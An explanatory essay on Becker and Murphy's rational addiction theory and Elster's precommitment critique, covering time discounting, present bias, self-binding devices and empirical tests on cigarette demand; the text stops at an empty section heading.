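# Becker and Murphy's rational addiction model and Elster's precommitment critique

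## Discounting, changes of mind and self-binding

Rational addiction is an economic theory that a person can become and stay addicted by following a consistent plan that already takes the later harms into account. The hardest case for the theory is a smoker who says she wants to stop and pays for something to stop her, but still smokes. The economist Schelling (1980) described a man who grinds up his cigarettes in the kitchen disposal and three hours later is looking for a shop that sells them.

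In *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988), the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued that even strong addictions usually come from forward-looking choice with stable preferences. Jon Elster, a political scientist and philosopher, objected that addicts are often torn, regret what they do and try to bind themselves in advance, something a consistent planner has no reason to do. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), Jonathan Gruber and Botond Kőszegi kept most of the 1988 model but assumed that smokers' preferences are inconsistent over time. On that basis, they argued for much higher cigarette taxes.

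Smokers' statements about quitting do little to decide between Becker and Murphy's model and Elster's critique. According to figures that Gruber and Kőszegi collected, about eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit, and 54 percent of serious attempts fail within a week. But a person who plans to quit once quitting gets easier could say the same things and fail just as often. Becker and Murphy compare her to a single person who wants to marry but has not managed to. It is harder to explain why a smoker would pay for something to stop her from smoking. Understanding why requires an account of how people weigh the future.

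### Constant discounting

Economists usually describe that weighing with a model that Paul Samuelson published in 1937. The person assigns a utility to each period (a number for how well off she will be in it), multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with delay, and adds up the results. Under exponential discounting the weight shrinks by the same proportion every period. With a discount factor δ of 0.7, utility one period ahead counts for 0.7 of its face value, two periods ahead for 0.49, and so on:

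Uₜ + δUₜ₊₁ + δ²Uₜ₊₂ + …

Becker and Murphy work in continuous time, so they use a rate of time preference σ and give utility t periods away a weight of e^(−σt). A discount factor δ of 0.7 corresponds to a σ of about 0.36. Samuelson thought it arbitrary to assume that people maximise a sum of utilities discounted this way. According to *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), economists adopted his discounted-utility model anyway because it was simple and elegant.

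The constant proportion matters because future dates get closer as time passes. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who chooses the best plan today will still choose it when she reconsiders later, having learned nothing new. If she will, her preferences are time-consistent. Strotz noticed that a future date can carry special weight for two reasons. He might look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, and that reason is as good in January as on the day before. Or he might weigh the date by how far off it is. Only this second kind of weight can lead him to change his plan, because it changes as the date approaches.

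For the plan to hold, the relative weight of any two future dates has to stay the same as both draw nearer. Strotz proved that only exponential discounting has this property. Each period's weight is then δ times the weight of the period before, so someone dividing her consumption between 1957 and 1958 reaches the same answer in 1956 as in 1957. Frederick and colleagues point out that she must also keep the same δ, because a person who discounts at one constant rate this year and a different constant rate next year will change her plans too.

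Becker and Murphy call an addict rational in the sense that she maximises utility consistently over time. They rightly describe this as a weak concept of rationality, since it allows any discount rate σ, however high. As σ grows, the weight on future harm falls towards zero, and in the limit even someone who ignores the future altogether counts as rational. Becker and Murphy question whether such a person should be called rational, and partly address the problem by letting σ stand for a short remaining life. Someone who does not discount the future for its own sake, but has ten years left, behaves roughly as if σ were one tenth. A rational addict in this sense need not be prudent, if prudence means giving later harm something like its full weight.

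### Present bias

Experiments suggest that many people do not discount at a constant rate. Frederick and colleagues describe one in which Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would need after a delay to match $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years, equivalent to annual discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 percent. Other experimenters found reversals, in which the same person may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

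The reversals came from choices people made at a single sitting, and nobody asked them again thirty days later to see whether they had switched. Daniel Read also found that people discounted a two-year period more heavily when he split it into three eight-month intervals than when he asked about it as a whole, and the discount rate did not fall from one interval to the next. Some of the apparent decline in discount rates over longer delays may therefore come from how the questions divide the period.

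The usual way to model the pattern keeps δ and adds one number, β, which lies below 1:

Uₜ + β(δUₜ₊₁ + δ²Uₜ₊₂ + …)

Economists use the term present bias for applying the same extra discount factor, β, to everything that is not immediate. The ratio of weights between two successive future periods is still δ, but between now and the next period it is βδ. When the next period arrives, the ratio between it and the one after changes from δ to βδ, and the person's plan may change as a result. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used the formula in 1968 for transfers between generations, and David Laibson adapted it in the 1990s to one person's choices over time. Gruber and Kőszegi infer a β of at least 0.7 from experiments with small rewards over a week, and cite the 0.6 that Laibson used.

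A present-biased person is naive if she doesn't know about her bias, and so plans as though her later selves will carry out her wishes. A sophisticated person expects to overweight the present again tomorrow, so she chooses the best plan among those she will actually follow. Gruber and Kőszegi model the sophisticated smoker as a series of selves playing a game against each other. Teenagers seem rather naive, judging by the figures Gruber and Kőszegi report. Of high-school seniors who smoked, 56 percent said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31 percent had quit by then. Among seniors who smoked more than a pack a day, 74 percent of those who had predicted they would stop were still smoking, compared with 72 percent of those who had predicted they would continue.

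### Two cigarettes

A small example shows how present bias differs from plain impatience. A person can smoke one cigarette today and one tomorrow. Each gives pleasure worth 6 when smoked and does harm worth 8 one period later. For simplicity, the example leaves out addiction by assuming that today's cigarette doesn't affect how much she enjoys or wants tomorrow's.

One smoker discounts steeply but has no present bias. The other has present bias, which reduces the weight of everything that is not immediate, but does not discount the future further. Each cell compares the pleasure with the harm, as the smoker weighs them at the time.

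| | Today's cigarette | Tomorrow's, judged today | Tomorrow's, judged tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steep discounter (β = 1, δ = 0.7) | 6 against 5.6: smoke | 4.2 against 3.92: smoke | 6 against 5.6: smoke |
| Present-biased (β = 0.7, δ = 1) | 6 against 5.6: smoke | 4.2 against 5.6: abstain | 6 against 5.6: smoke |

The steep discounter and the present-biased smoker face the same numbers today and smoke the same amount, so an observer who only counted cigarettes could not tell them apart. But the steep discounter plans to smoke tomorrow and does, while the present-biased smoker plans to abstain tomorrow and then smokes.

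Making the first smoker more impatient does not produce a conflict. With δ at 0.1, she weighs a pleasure of 6 against a harm of 0.8 when deciding whether to smoke today, and 0.6 against 0.08 when thinking about tomorrow. The delay shrinks pleasure and harm by the same factor, so it cannot change which is larger. In general, for pleasure p and harm h, a person smokes now but wants to abstain later only when p lies between βδh and δh. Without present bias (β = 1), the two bounds are equal and this conflict cannot arise.

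Suppose someone offers to make tomorrow's cigarette impossible. The steep discounter would lose 0.28 units of utility (4.2 minus 3.92), so she would give something up to keep the option. The present-biased smoker would give up as much as 1.4 units today to remove it if she is sophisticated, but nothing if she is naive, since she expects to abstain anyway. Steep discounting alone therefore gives no motive for self-binding. The motive comes from expecting to disagree with oneself later. Ainslie (2012), in *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control*, similarly argues that nothing in an exponential discounter's preferences would make her want to be more patient.

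### Precommitment

Precommitment, or self-binding, means restricting or penalising one's own future options to prevent a choice that one expects to make and now opposes. Strotz's definition included both forms, since a person can either settle her future conduct irrevocably or arrange a penalty for her future self. The penalty need not be large. In the example, smoking tomorrow is worth only 0.4 to the smoker when tomorrow comes, so an immediate fine of 0.5 will deter her. She never pays the fine because she doesn't smoke, and by today's valuation it gains her 1.4.

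Real self-binding devices are much like this. Schelling (1978), in *Egonomics, or the art of self-management*, mentions smokers who carry no cigarettes and so have to ask other people for them. Gruber and Kőszegi cite people who bet with friends that they will stop, and a study whose subjects tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette over their daily limit.

Some of the things a smoker buys to help her quit are not precommitment. Gruber and Kőszegi distinguish quitting aids, which make not smoking less unpleasant, from self-control devices, which make smoking worse. A time-consistent smoker might well buy an aid, because it improves an option she may want to take. She generally has no use for a device that only makes an option worse, because she would either have turned that option down anyway or have been glad of it. A smoker who pays a clinic for relief from withdrawal may therefore be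 perfectly consistent, but something like the torn dollar bill is hard to reconcile with consistent planning.

If present bias is common, one might expect more self-binding than there is. Strotz expected more too, and he explained the shortfall by uncertainty. People do not know what they will want or what opportunities will arise, so they value keeping their options open, and a binding commitment removes options. The absence of self-binding does not show that people are consistent, since they may be naive, or sophisticated but wary of committing themselves.

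People may also be able to keep to a plan without any outside device. If the smoker in the example could treat both cigarettes as a single choice, she would weigh a gain of 0.4 today against a loss of 1.4 tomorrow and refuse both. Ainslie thinks willpower works roughly like this, as people come to see each choice as a precedent for later ones. He cites an experiment by Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello in which students chose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. More of them waited for the larger reward when they had to make five such choices at once than when they expected to make them one at a time.

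Ainslie doubts that the β-δ formula can explain this, because it yields much patience only if δ is close to 1, as it is in the example. He prefers a true hyperbola, on which a reward of size A at delay D is worth A/(1 + kD), where k measures impatience. For example, if four rewards of 10 arrive after 10, 20, 30 and 40 time units, and the first is worth 1 at the start on both curves, the series is worth 1.11 on a steep exponential curve and 2.15 on the hyperbola. He says economists settled on β and δ mainly because the mathematics is easier.

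### From Strotz to Ulysses

Strotz thought that most people start out overvaluing whatever is near in time. They resolve to give up smoking "after the week-end", then put it off again when the week-end is over. Some never notice that they keep doing this, and he called them spendthrifts. Others learn from their parents and from social pressure to plan consistently. A few learn this so thoroughly that they come to discount exponentially, and Strotz wrote that precommitment "is never attractive" to such a person. He was unsure whose wishes should count when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. He tentatively suggested trusting people's judgement about their own future when all the periods they are comparing are far off. On this view, Mr Smith can weigh 1960 against 1970 as well as anybody while both are years away, but his judgement deserves more suspicion when he chooses something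 that gives him pleasure now and leaves him worse off later.

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people, and explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices or incomes, some of them hidden. Addiction was one of their test cases. Past consumption builds up a stock, which they called consumption capital, and this changes the hidden price of further enjoyment. Someone who has listened to a lot of good music gets more from each further hour. A heroin user finds euphoria harder to produce with each dose, and may take more heroin while enjoying it less. On their account, tastes have not changed in either case.

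Stigler and Becker were stricter about discounting than Becker later became. In a footnote they say that stable preferences, consistently applied, imply a discount rate of zero, and they close by claiming to know of no significant behaviour that time preference has helped explain. The 1988 model drops this restriction and lets the discount rate, σ, take any value.

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* appeared in 1979, two years after Stigler and Becker's paper. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. Strotz had already used this passage as the epigraph to his paper. Elster made Ulysses the model for a general study of people who foresee their own irrationality and act on that knowledge.

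People can have reason to bind themselves even without present bias. Ulysses need not overweight the present, since he expects the song itself to change what he wants. Becker and Murphy exclude this kind of conflict by assuming stable tastes, and they exclude the kind Strotz described by assuming exponential discounting. They cite Elster's book among the accounts in which different personalities fight for control of a person's behaviour. In contrast to these accounts, their addict follows a single plan for her present and future behaviour.

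## Becker and Murphy's model: addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy's addict plans her consumption over her whole life, knowing how smoking today will change what she wants later. Her utility at any moment is u(y, c, S), where y is her current consumption of other goods, c is her current consumption of the addictive good, and S is her stock of consumption capital from past consumption of the addictive good. She chooses c and y over time to maximize her total utility, discounted at the rate σ, within the limits of her wealth and earnings.

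The stock changes according to

dS/dt = c − d·S

The left side is the rate at which S changes, and the depreciation rate d is how fast the stock fades. With d at 0.3 a year, a woman who smokes 12 cigarettes a day keeps her stock steady at 40, because 0.3 × 40 = 12. If she smokes less, her stock shrinks.

Each cigarette adds to the stock, and a larger stock lowers her later utility and perhaps her earnings. Becker and Murphy define the full price of a harmful good as its market price plus the money value of this future harm. Suppose a unit of stock initially does harm worth m a year, the harm fades at rate d, and she discounts it at rate σ. The total is then m/(σ + d). With d at 0.3, this comes to 2.5m if σ is 0.1, but only about 1.7m if σ is 0.3. The full price of the same cigarette is therefore lower for a more impatient person.

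In beneficial addictions like jogging, by contrast, the stock of past consumption raises later utility, so the full price is below the market price. Becker and Murphy therefore expect drug addicts to be oriented towards the present and joggers towards the future.

### Reinforcement and tolerance

Tolerance means that a given amount of the good is less satisfying to someone who has consumed more of it in the past. Reinforcement means that consuming more now leads to consuming more later. A person can want more of something that satisfies her less because tolerance concerns how well off she is, while reinforcement depends on how much difference the next cigarette makes. Suppose an evening is worth 10 to a non-smoker without a cigarette and 11 with one, and 4 to a smoker without a cigarette and 8 with one. The smoker is worse off either way, but the cigarette adds 4 to her evening and only 1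 to the non-smoker's.

Grossman and Chaloupka (1998), in *A Survey of Economic Models of Addictive Behavior*, describe reinforcement in just these terms, as past consumption raising the marginal utility of present consumption (the extra utility from a little more). In the 1988 model this is necessary for addiction but not sufficient, because a larger stock also raises the full price. Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good only if consuming more of it now raises her consumption later. This property is adjacent complementarity, and it holds when

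(σ + 2d)α_cs > −α_ss

The α terms come from a quadratic approximation to her utility, including effects on her earnings. α_cs is the amount by which an extra unit of stock raises the marginal utility of c. α_ss is negative, and its size shows how much worse each further unit of stock is than the one before. α_cc is also negative and shows how quickly the marginal utility of c falls as she consumes more at one time. The condition compares the pull of past consumption with the growing harm. Impatience (a high σ) and rapid fading (a high d) both strengthen the pull relative to the harm, because they make the later harm count for less.

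Take α_cs = 0.44 and α_ss = −0.2. For a person with σ = 0.1 and d = 0.1, the left side is 0.132 and the right side is 0.2, so she is not potentially addicted. Smoking more in the past makes her next cigarette more enjoyable, but she responds by smoking less, because the stock fades slowly and the further harm would outweigh the extra enjoyment. If d is 0.3 instead, the left side is 0.308 and she is potentially addicted. Whether a good is potentially addictive therefore depends on both the person and the good. Becker and Murphy say that liquor, jogging and religion are each addictive to some people and not to others.

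### Stable and unstable steady states

Potential addiction need not lead to heavy use. That depends on where the person starts and on what happens near her steady state, the level of consumption that exactly replaces what fades from the stock. If the steady state is stable, she drifts back to it after a disturbance. If it is unstable, a small disturbance grows. The sign of the following quantity decides which:

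B = d(σ + d) + α_ss/α_cc + (σ + 2d)α_cs/α_cc

The first two terms are positive, and the third is negative whenever past consumption makes the good more attractive. The steady state is stable if B is positive. Strong complementarity makes B negative and the steady state unstable.

Suppose two smokers both have d = 0.3, α_cc = −1, α_ss = −0.2 and α_cs = 0.44, and differ only in σ, which equals the interest rate in each case. Each has a steady state of 12 cigarettes a day with a stock of 40.

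| | Patient smoker (σ = 0.1) | Impatient smoker (σ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| (σ + 2d)α_cs, compared with −α_ss = 0.2 | 0.308 | 0.396 |
| B | 0.012 | −0.016 |
| Daily smoking at a stock of 44 (13.2 would maintain it) | 12.9 | 13.5 |
| Daily smoking at a stock of 36 (10.8 would maintain it) | 11.1 | 10.5 |

Both smokers are potentially addicted. At a stock of 44, the patient smoker smokes more than her usual 12 a day, but too little to maintain the stock, so she moves back towards 12, closing half the gap in about ten years. The impatient smoker at the same stock smokes slightly more than enough to maintain it. Her stock grows, which makes her smoke more, and her distance from the steady state doubles about every ten years. If she starts at 36, the same process runs downwards until she abstains. The pattern switches at a σ of about 0.19.

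The impatient smoker foresees all of this, and her consumption climbs year after year as part of a plan she never wants to revise. Becker and Murphy call this a rational "pathological" addiction, and they need unstable steady states to explain it.

Consumption cannot rise forever. If the complementarity weakens as the stock grows, a second steady state appears above the first, and this one is stable. People then move away from the lower steady state, either towards abstention or towards a substantial habit, and few go on consuming a little. Becker and Murphy say cigarettes and cocaine fit this pattern. Alcohol fits it less well, they say, because it is not addictive for many drinkers.

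Some evidence supports the link between addiction and impatience. Takahashi (2010), in *A neuroeconomic theory of bidirectional synaptic plasticity and addiction*, cites an earlier study of his in which habitual smokers who took in more nicotine each day also discounted the future more. But addiction may instead cause impatience. Grossman and Chaloupka report an argument by Becker and Casey Mulligan that people can invest in becoming more patient, and that an addict has less reason to do so because her future looks worse.

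### Cold turkey, binges and stress

Becker and Murphy explain quitting "cold turkey" by the strength of the addiction alone, without assuming that the smoker doesn't trust herself to cut down. When complementarity is strong enough, heavy smoking now and heavy smoking later make each other more worthwhile, and the same is true of abstaining. A moderate plan is worse than either. The unstable steady state is replaced by a critical stock, above which the best plan is to smoke heavily and below which it is to stop. For a smoker just above this point, a small price rise or some minor event may be enough to make stopping the better plan, and her smoking then drops at once. She accepts a large short-term loss for a larger long-term gain.

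The jump requires α_cs² to exceed α_cc × α_ss, and B to be below −σ²/4. In the example, raising α_cs from 0.44 to 0.45 is enough to produce the jump for the impatient smoker, provided there is some upper limit on how much she can smoke. Becker and Murphy even say that strong addictions end only with cold turkey. In their model, abrupt quitting is compatible with consistent planning, but it is not strong evidence of such planning, since a person who feared her own weakness might quit in the same way.

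Becker and Murphy's model needs a second stock to produce cycles of bingeing and cutting back. In their example of overeating, one stock is "eating capital", which makes a person want to eat more and fades quickly, and the other is weight, which makes her want to eat less and fades slowly. When she starts eating more, eating capital builds up first and makes her eat still more. Her weight rises more slowly, but eventually makes her cut back. Her eating capital then runs down quickly, so she goes on eating little even after her weight has begun to fall. Once she is light enough, the cycle starts again.

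Unstable steady states also explain how a temporary event can cause a lasting addiction. Suppose the impatient smoker has a stock of 36 and is on her way to abstaining when a year of severe stress makes cigarettes more valuable to her. If her smoking that year raises her stock to 44, she will go on smoking more and more after the stress ends, even though her tastes and the price are the same as before.

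Becker and Murphy apply this to soldiers who became addicted to heroin in Vietnam. Most gave up drugs after returning to the United States, but many did not, and others switched to alcohol. The model can fit all of these outcomes, depending on how much stock each man had when he returned. Nobody measured that stock, so the veterans' experience illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test it.

The 1988 model assumes that people foresee the events that will affect them, so it explains little about chance relapses. Economists have since added random shocks to the stock. According to *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026), these versions produce random relapses and cycles of abstinence and bingeing while keeping the addict a forward-looking maximiser.

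### How addicts respond to prices

Becker and Murphy argue that addicts respond to price in the long run, even if they barely do in the short run, despite their reputation for buying the same amount whatever the price. When the price rises permanently, the smoker cuts down a little, her stock shrinks, and the smaller stock leads her to cut down further. For the patient smoker in the example, the immediate fall in smoking is a bit less than a quarter of the eventual fall, which is ten times what it would be if past smoking had no effect on her utility. The long-run response varies inversely with B, so among people who settle at a stable level, the more addicted respond more.

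Unstable steady states can add to this effect. A higher price raises the threshold above which a habit grows and below which it fades, so people who were just above the threshold, some of whom may be heavy smokers, fall below it.

Information about future harm should work like a price rise, because it increases the full price. Eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34 percent. Becker and Murphy say this fall "blatantly contradicts" the view that most smokers are myopic. It is good evidence that many smokers give some weight to distant harm, but it doesn't show that they weigh it the same way every time they reconsider.

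Becker and Murphy's model differs most clearly from a myopic one in predicting that an expected future price rise reduces consumption today. In a myopic model, past consumption shapes what a person wants now, but she ignores the future. She responds to today's price and, through the stock built up by her past consumption, to past prices. News that cigarettes will cost more next year doesn't change how much she smokes now.

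A forward-looking smoker values smoking today partly because it will make next year's cigarettes more enjoyable. If she expects to buy fewer next year because the price will rise, she gets less of that benefit and still suffers the harm, so she cuts down now. The effect is larger the longer she has known about the rise, because she will have been running down her stock. Because she looks ahead, a temporary price rise reduces her current smoking less than a permanent one.

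### The test on American cigarette sales

Becker and Murphy tested this prediction with the economist Michael Grossman. Their study, Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, uses a simplified model in which the stock lasts only one year. The equation to estimate is then

Cₜ = θCₜ₋₁ + δθCₜ₊₁ − φPₜ

where C is cigarette consumption in a given year, P is the price, θ measures the strength of the addiction and φ the direct effect of the price. Next year's consumption appears because the smoker is already planning it. If she is myopic, that term drops out. If she is rational, its coefficient should be the same as the one on last year's consumption, multiplied by the discount factor δ. Dividing one coefficient by the other therefore gives an estimate of δ.

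Becker, Grossman and Murphy describe the data and results in detail in the working-paper version (1990). They used annual cigarette sales per person in the American states from 1955 to 1985, about 1,500 observations. Much of the variation in price came from state taxes, which differed widely and averaged 6.4 cents on a pack costing about 30 cents (in 1967 dollars). The researchers adjusted for income, lasting differences between states, nationwide changes from year to year, and people buying or smuggling cigarettes across state lines.

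Comparing smoking in adjacent years directly would have been misleading. If something unmeasured, such as a stressful decade, makes people in a state smoke a lot for several years, then smoking in adjacent years will move together even if cigarettes are not addictive. Becker and colleagues therefore used future prices as an instrument for future consumption. In effect, they tested whether this year's smoking was related to only the part of next year's smoking that they could predict from next year's price. They treated past consumption the same way, and in most versions added taxes as further instruments.

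Both coefficients were positive, between 0.38 and 0.48 for past consumption and between 0.13 and 0.24 for future consumption. A permanent price rise of 10 percent reduced smoking by about 4 percent in the short run and 7.5 percent in the long run. An unexpected rise lasting only one year reduced it by about 3 percent in that year. When people expected such a rise a year ahead, they smoked about 0.7 percent less in the year before it. According to the published abstract, because smoking falls more in the long run than in the short run, a higher federal cigarette tax will eventually raise considerably less extra revenue than it does at first.

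The estimates of the discount factor δ, however, ranged from 0.31 to 0.64, which corresponds to discounting next year's utility at between 56 and 223 percent a year. Becker and colleagues called these estimates of δ implausibly low. They suggested that because smokers cannot foresee prices perfectly, the prices in the data are a poor measure of what smokers expected, which makes the estimated response to the future too small.

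They also estimated a more general version in which the stock fades gradually, as it does in the 1988 model. Fixing δ anywhere between 0.7 and 0.95 did not make the fit significantly worse, so the data provide little evidence about how heavily smokers discount the future. In this version, a rise in next year's price had almost no effect on smoking this year, although the statistical test still firmly rejected myopia. Becker and colleagues concede that these estimates do not fully support rational addiction.

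Studies of other data gave similar results. Chaloupka's *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) used a national health survey of individual adults and also rejected myopia, though it found smaller long-run elasticities, between −0.27 and −0.38 (an elasticity is the percentage change in consumption for a 1 percent rise in price). Younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others. Grossman and Chaloupka give typical short-run and long-run elasticities of −0.41 and −0.65 for the number of alcoholic drinks, and −0.70 and −1.35 for cocaine. Only the response to the future can count against myopia, however, because the long-run response to a price rise would be larger even for a myopic addict, whose stock also shrinks after the rise.

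Discussing their findings in March 2009, Murphy told Clement (2009), in *Interview with Kevin Murphy*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, that people look "mostly rational" but not completely so. On a scale where a myopic smoker's response to future prices is 0 and a fully rational smoker's is 1, he put the evidence at 0.7 or 0.75 and called it a "75 percent victory". His figures are a little higher than the main estimates in the working paper, where the future coefficient is at most 0.64 of the past one, though the ratio reaches 0.69 in the general version.

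The missing quarter may also not measure irrationality. A consistent smoker who discounts at 33 percent a year would have a δ of 0.75. A weak response to future prices could mean that smokers partly ignore the future, or only that they are impatient.

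## Elster's objection: ambivalence, regret and self-binding

Elster's objection is about whether smokers approve of their own smoking, which sales figures can't show, though they can show that smokers look ahead. He does not think addicts are helpless. According to Christian Perring's 2001 review of *Strong Feelings*, Elster's 1999 book on emotion and addiction, Elster cites evidence that addicts can often control their behaviour when they have an incentive, and that alcoholism falls when alcohol costs more. Holton's lecture notes *Addiction I* (2009) report that Denmark raised its tax on akvavit in 1918, increasing the retail price by 1,200 percent. Yearly consumption per person fell from 5.1 litres to 1.1, and alcohol-related deaths fell steeply.

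Elster and Becker agree that addicts make choices but disagree about whether those choices follow a consistent plan. Elster and Skog (1999), in the *Introduction* to their collection *Getting Hooked*, treat addiction as a case of weakness of will, which means acting against one's own better judgement. In the same book, Skog (1999), in *Rationality, Irrationality, and Addiction*, says that a rational person must at least act according to her preferences, and that addicts seem not to, since they often say they would like to stop. But people can say this without meaning it, so the argument depends mainly on what addicts do to stop themselves.

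### The argument from self-binding

Elster argues that many addicts bind themselves. A consistent planner gains nothing by doing this, as the example of the steep discounter with two cigarettes illustrated, so addicts who bind themselves are not consistent planners. This conclusion does not apply to other addicts, who may be just as Becker and Murphy describe.

Elster provides the general theory of self-binding. Elster (2000), in *Ulysses Revisited*, the first chapter of his book *Ulysses Unbound*, explains why people, who ordinarily prefer more options to fewer and earlier rewards to later ones, might want the opposite. They may want to protect themselves against passion, a change in their preferences, or time inconsistency. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, delay it, or keep themselves from knowing that it exists. Elster (2015), in *Responding to Irrationality*, discusses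 precautions like these as second-best rationality, meaning that a person who knows she is prone to a mistake can take steps to avoid it.

Ainslie (1999) makes the most direct argument from self-binding against Becker and Murphy. In his chapter of *Getting Hooked*, he argues that a consistent maximiser cannot be apprehensive about something she knows she will do and regret. She therefore never has a reason to buy disulfiram, a drug that makes people ill if they drink.

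Disulfiram is a self-control device because it makes drinking worse, while a nicotine patch is a quitting aid because it makes not smoking easier. Holton works through a simplified example of Skog's that helps to show why a consistent addict might buy the patch but not the disulfiram. Abstaining is worth 80 in every period. Using the drug is worth 100 the first time and, because of tolerance, 70 every time after that. An addict who stops gets only 40 in the first period, because of withdrawal, and 80 from then on. The table gives the total value of each plan at three discount factors.

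| Discount factor (δ) | Never used: start or abstain | Already using: continue or stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 205 or 200: start | 175 or 160: continue |
| 0.7 | 263 or 267: abstain | 233 or 227: continue |
| 0.9 | 730 or 800: abstain | 700 or 760: stop |

The person with a δ of 0.7 would not choose to start. But if a stressful event gets her started, her best plan is to continue, and Holton points out that she may wish she had never started. Suppose a patch raises the value of her first period of withdrawal from 40 to 50. Stopping would then be worth 237, so she would gladly use the patch and quit.

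Now suppose that instead of a patch, someone offers to fine her 5 in every period in which she uses the drug. Continuing would then be worth only 217, so she would stop, which is worth 227. But continuing without the fine is worth 233, so she would refuse the fine because it would make her quit. In this model, an addict can therefore regret her addiction, look for treatment and still be consistent, but she cannot want the fine.

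### Craving, cues and discount rates

In *Strong Feelings* (1999), Elster recalls smoking 40 cigarettes a day before he quit. He smoked when things went well and when they went badly, and both before and after doing anything difficult. Cigarettes marked off the parts of his day, and he describes this craving as a desire for order and control rather than for nicotine. If he is right, a nicotine patch would do little to relieve it.

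According to Perring, Elster thought craving might distort a choice in two ways. It may narrow a person's attention until some options and consequences "disappear from the cognitive horizon", or she may still see them all but temporarily care less about the future. Elster was not sure that the first ever happens or that the second could fully explain addiction, and he did not expect neurophysiology to settle the matter soon.

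Both differ from ordinary present bias, which is present whether or not the person has a craving. In his 2005–06 lectures at the Collège de France, Elster listed hyperbolic discounting and triggers, or cues, as separate causes of preference reversals. The difference affects which precautions are worth taking. Hiding the ashtray helps a smoker who is merely present-biased only if it also makes cigarettes harder to get. If the sight of the ashtray sets off her craving, hiding it may be enough. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) discusses the traditional idea that people precommit in a cold state to forestall decisions they would make in a hot one. That idea fits craving better than it fits a constant present bias.

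There is good evidence that cues matter. Holton cites an experiment by Shepard Siegel in which a large dose of heroin killed 96 percent of rats that had never had the drug. Among rats used to heroin, it killed 64 percent of those that received it in an unfamiliar place and 32 percent of those that received it in their usual place. The effect of a dose evidently depends on more than the stock S of past consumption. The experiment shows that surroundings affect the body's tolerance, but it does not show that craving narrows human attention.

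Elster uses the narrowing of attention to explain irresistible desires, but Perring also doubts this explanation. He thinks it describes something different, since a person who has lost sight of the alternatives has not been overpowered by a desire. He also questions Elster's proposal to treat behaviour as insensitive to rewards until experiments show otherwise. Perring would rather admit that we don't know whether it is, which seems the better policy.

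Elster's disagreement with Becker over discount rates is narrow. According to Perring, Elster accepts that a person who cares little about the future can rationally act on that preference, but he considers it irrational when craving makes someone who used to give weight to later consequences stop doing so. The 1988 model cannot represent this change because it holds each person's discount rate, σ, fixed.

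In *Explaining Social Behavior* (2007), Elster also raised a difficulty for Becker and Mulligan's idea of investing in patience. He argued that a person who cares little about the future would have no reason to take a pill that made her care more. By Skog's numbers, the addict with a δ of 0.7 would quit if the pill raised it to 0.9. But by her present standards, quitting is worth 227 and continuing is worth 233, so she would not take the pill. She might take it if patience were pleasant in itself, for example because she would enjoy looking forward to things.

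### How many addicts bind themselves?

Besides betting with friends, smokers who try to quit on their own often tell people about the attempt, so that failure will be embarrassing. This evidence, collected by Gruber and Kőszegi, shows that self-binding exists, but not how common it is. Experiments with penalties like the torn dollar bill may reflect the researchers' views more than what smokers would choose.

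A field experiment in the Philippines gives a better idea of the demand. In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman describe how a bank offered randomly chosen smokers a savings account that paid no interest. A smoker who signed up deposited money over six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. If she passed, she got the money back, and if she failed, it went to charity.

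Eleven percent of the smokers who received the offer signed up. Those who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and the effect persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. Three points is a small average effect across everyone who got the offer, but if the offer changed only the behaviour of those who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.

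The sign-ups are hard for Becker and Murphy's model to explain. A consistent smoker who is certain to quit gets back only what she put in, and one who is less than certain should expect to lose money. Some people may have signed to please the bank's staff or to show their families that they were serious, but this is unlikely to explain all the sign-ups. The 1988 model can explain the lasting effect, because six months without cigarettes runs down the stock, and after that staying off them may be the best plan.

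A larger American trial, by Scott Halpern and colleagues (2015), compared deposits with plain rewards. Some smokers could earn about $800 for quitting. Others had to deposit $150, which they would get back with a further $650 if they quit. Ninety percent of those offered rewards accepted, compared with 13.7 percent of those offered deposits. Six months later, 15.7 percent of those offered rewards had stayed off cigarettes, against 10.2 percent of those offered deposits and 6.0 percent of those who got the usual care. But among people who would have accepted either scheme, the researchers estimated that deposits produced a quit rate 13.2 percentage points higher than rewards did.

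This is weaker evidence of self-binding than the Philippine trial, because the American deposit came with a prize. Leaving aside risk and the effort of quitting, a consistent smoker would gain money on average if her chance of success was above about 19 percent (150 divided by 800). The American figures do show that few people will risk their own money, even on good terms.

So about one smoker in ten accepts such a contract, and "many addicts bind themselves" is probably too strong. But those who refuse are not necessarily consistent planners. The economists Keith Ericson and David Laibson note that a person can have preferences that favour the present without wanting commitment. She may also rely on a personal rule instead. Ainslie thinks such rules work, but that one lapse damages a person's confidence that she will keep the rule in future. A smoker who gives in after dinner may protect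 the rest of her resolution by deciding that she cannot control her after-dinner smoking, and she then loses control of it.

### Failed forecasts and regret

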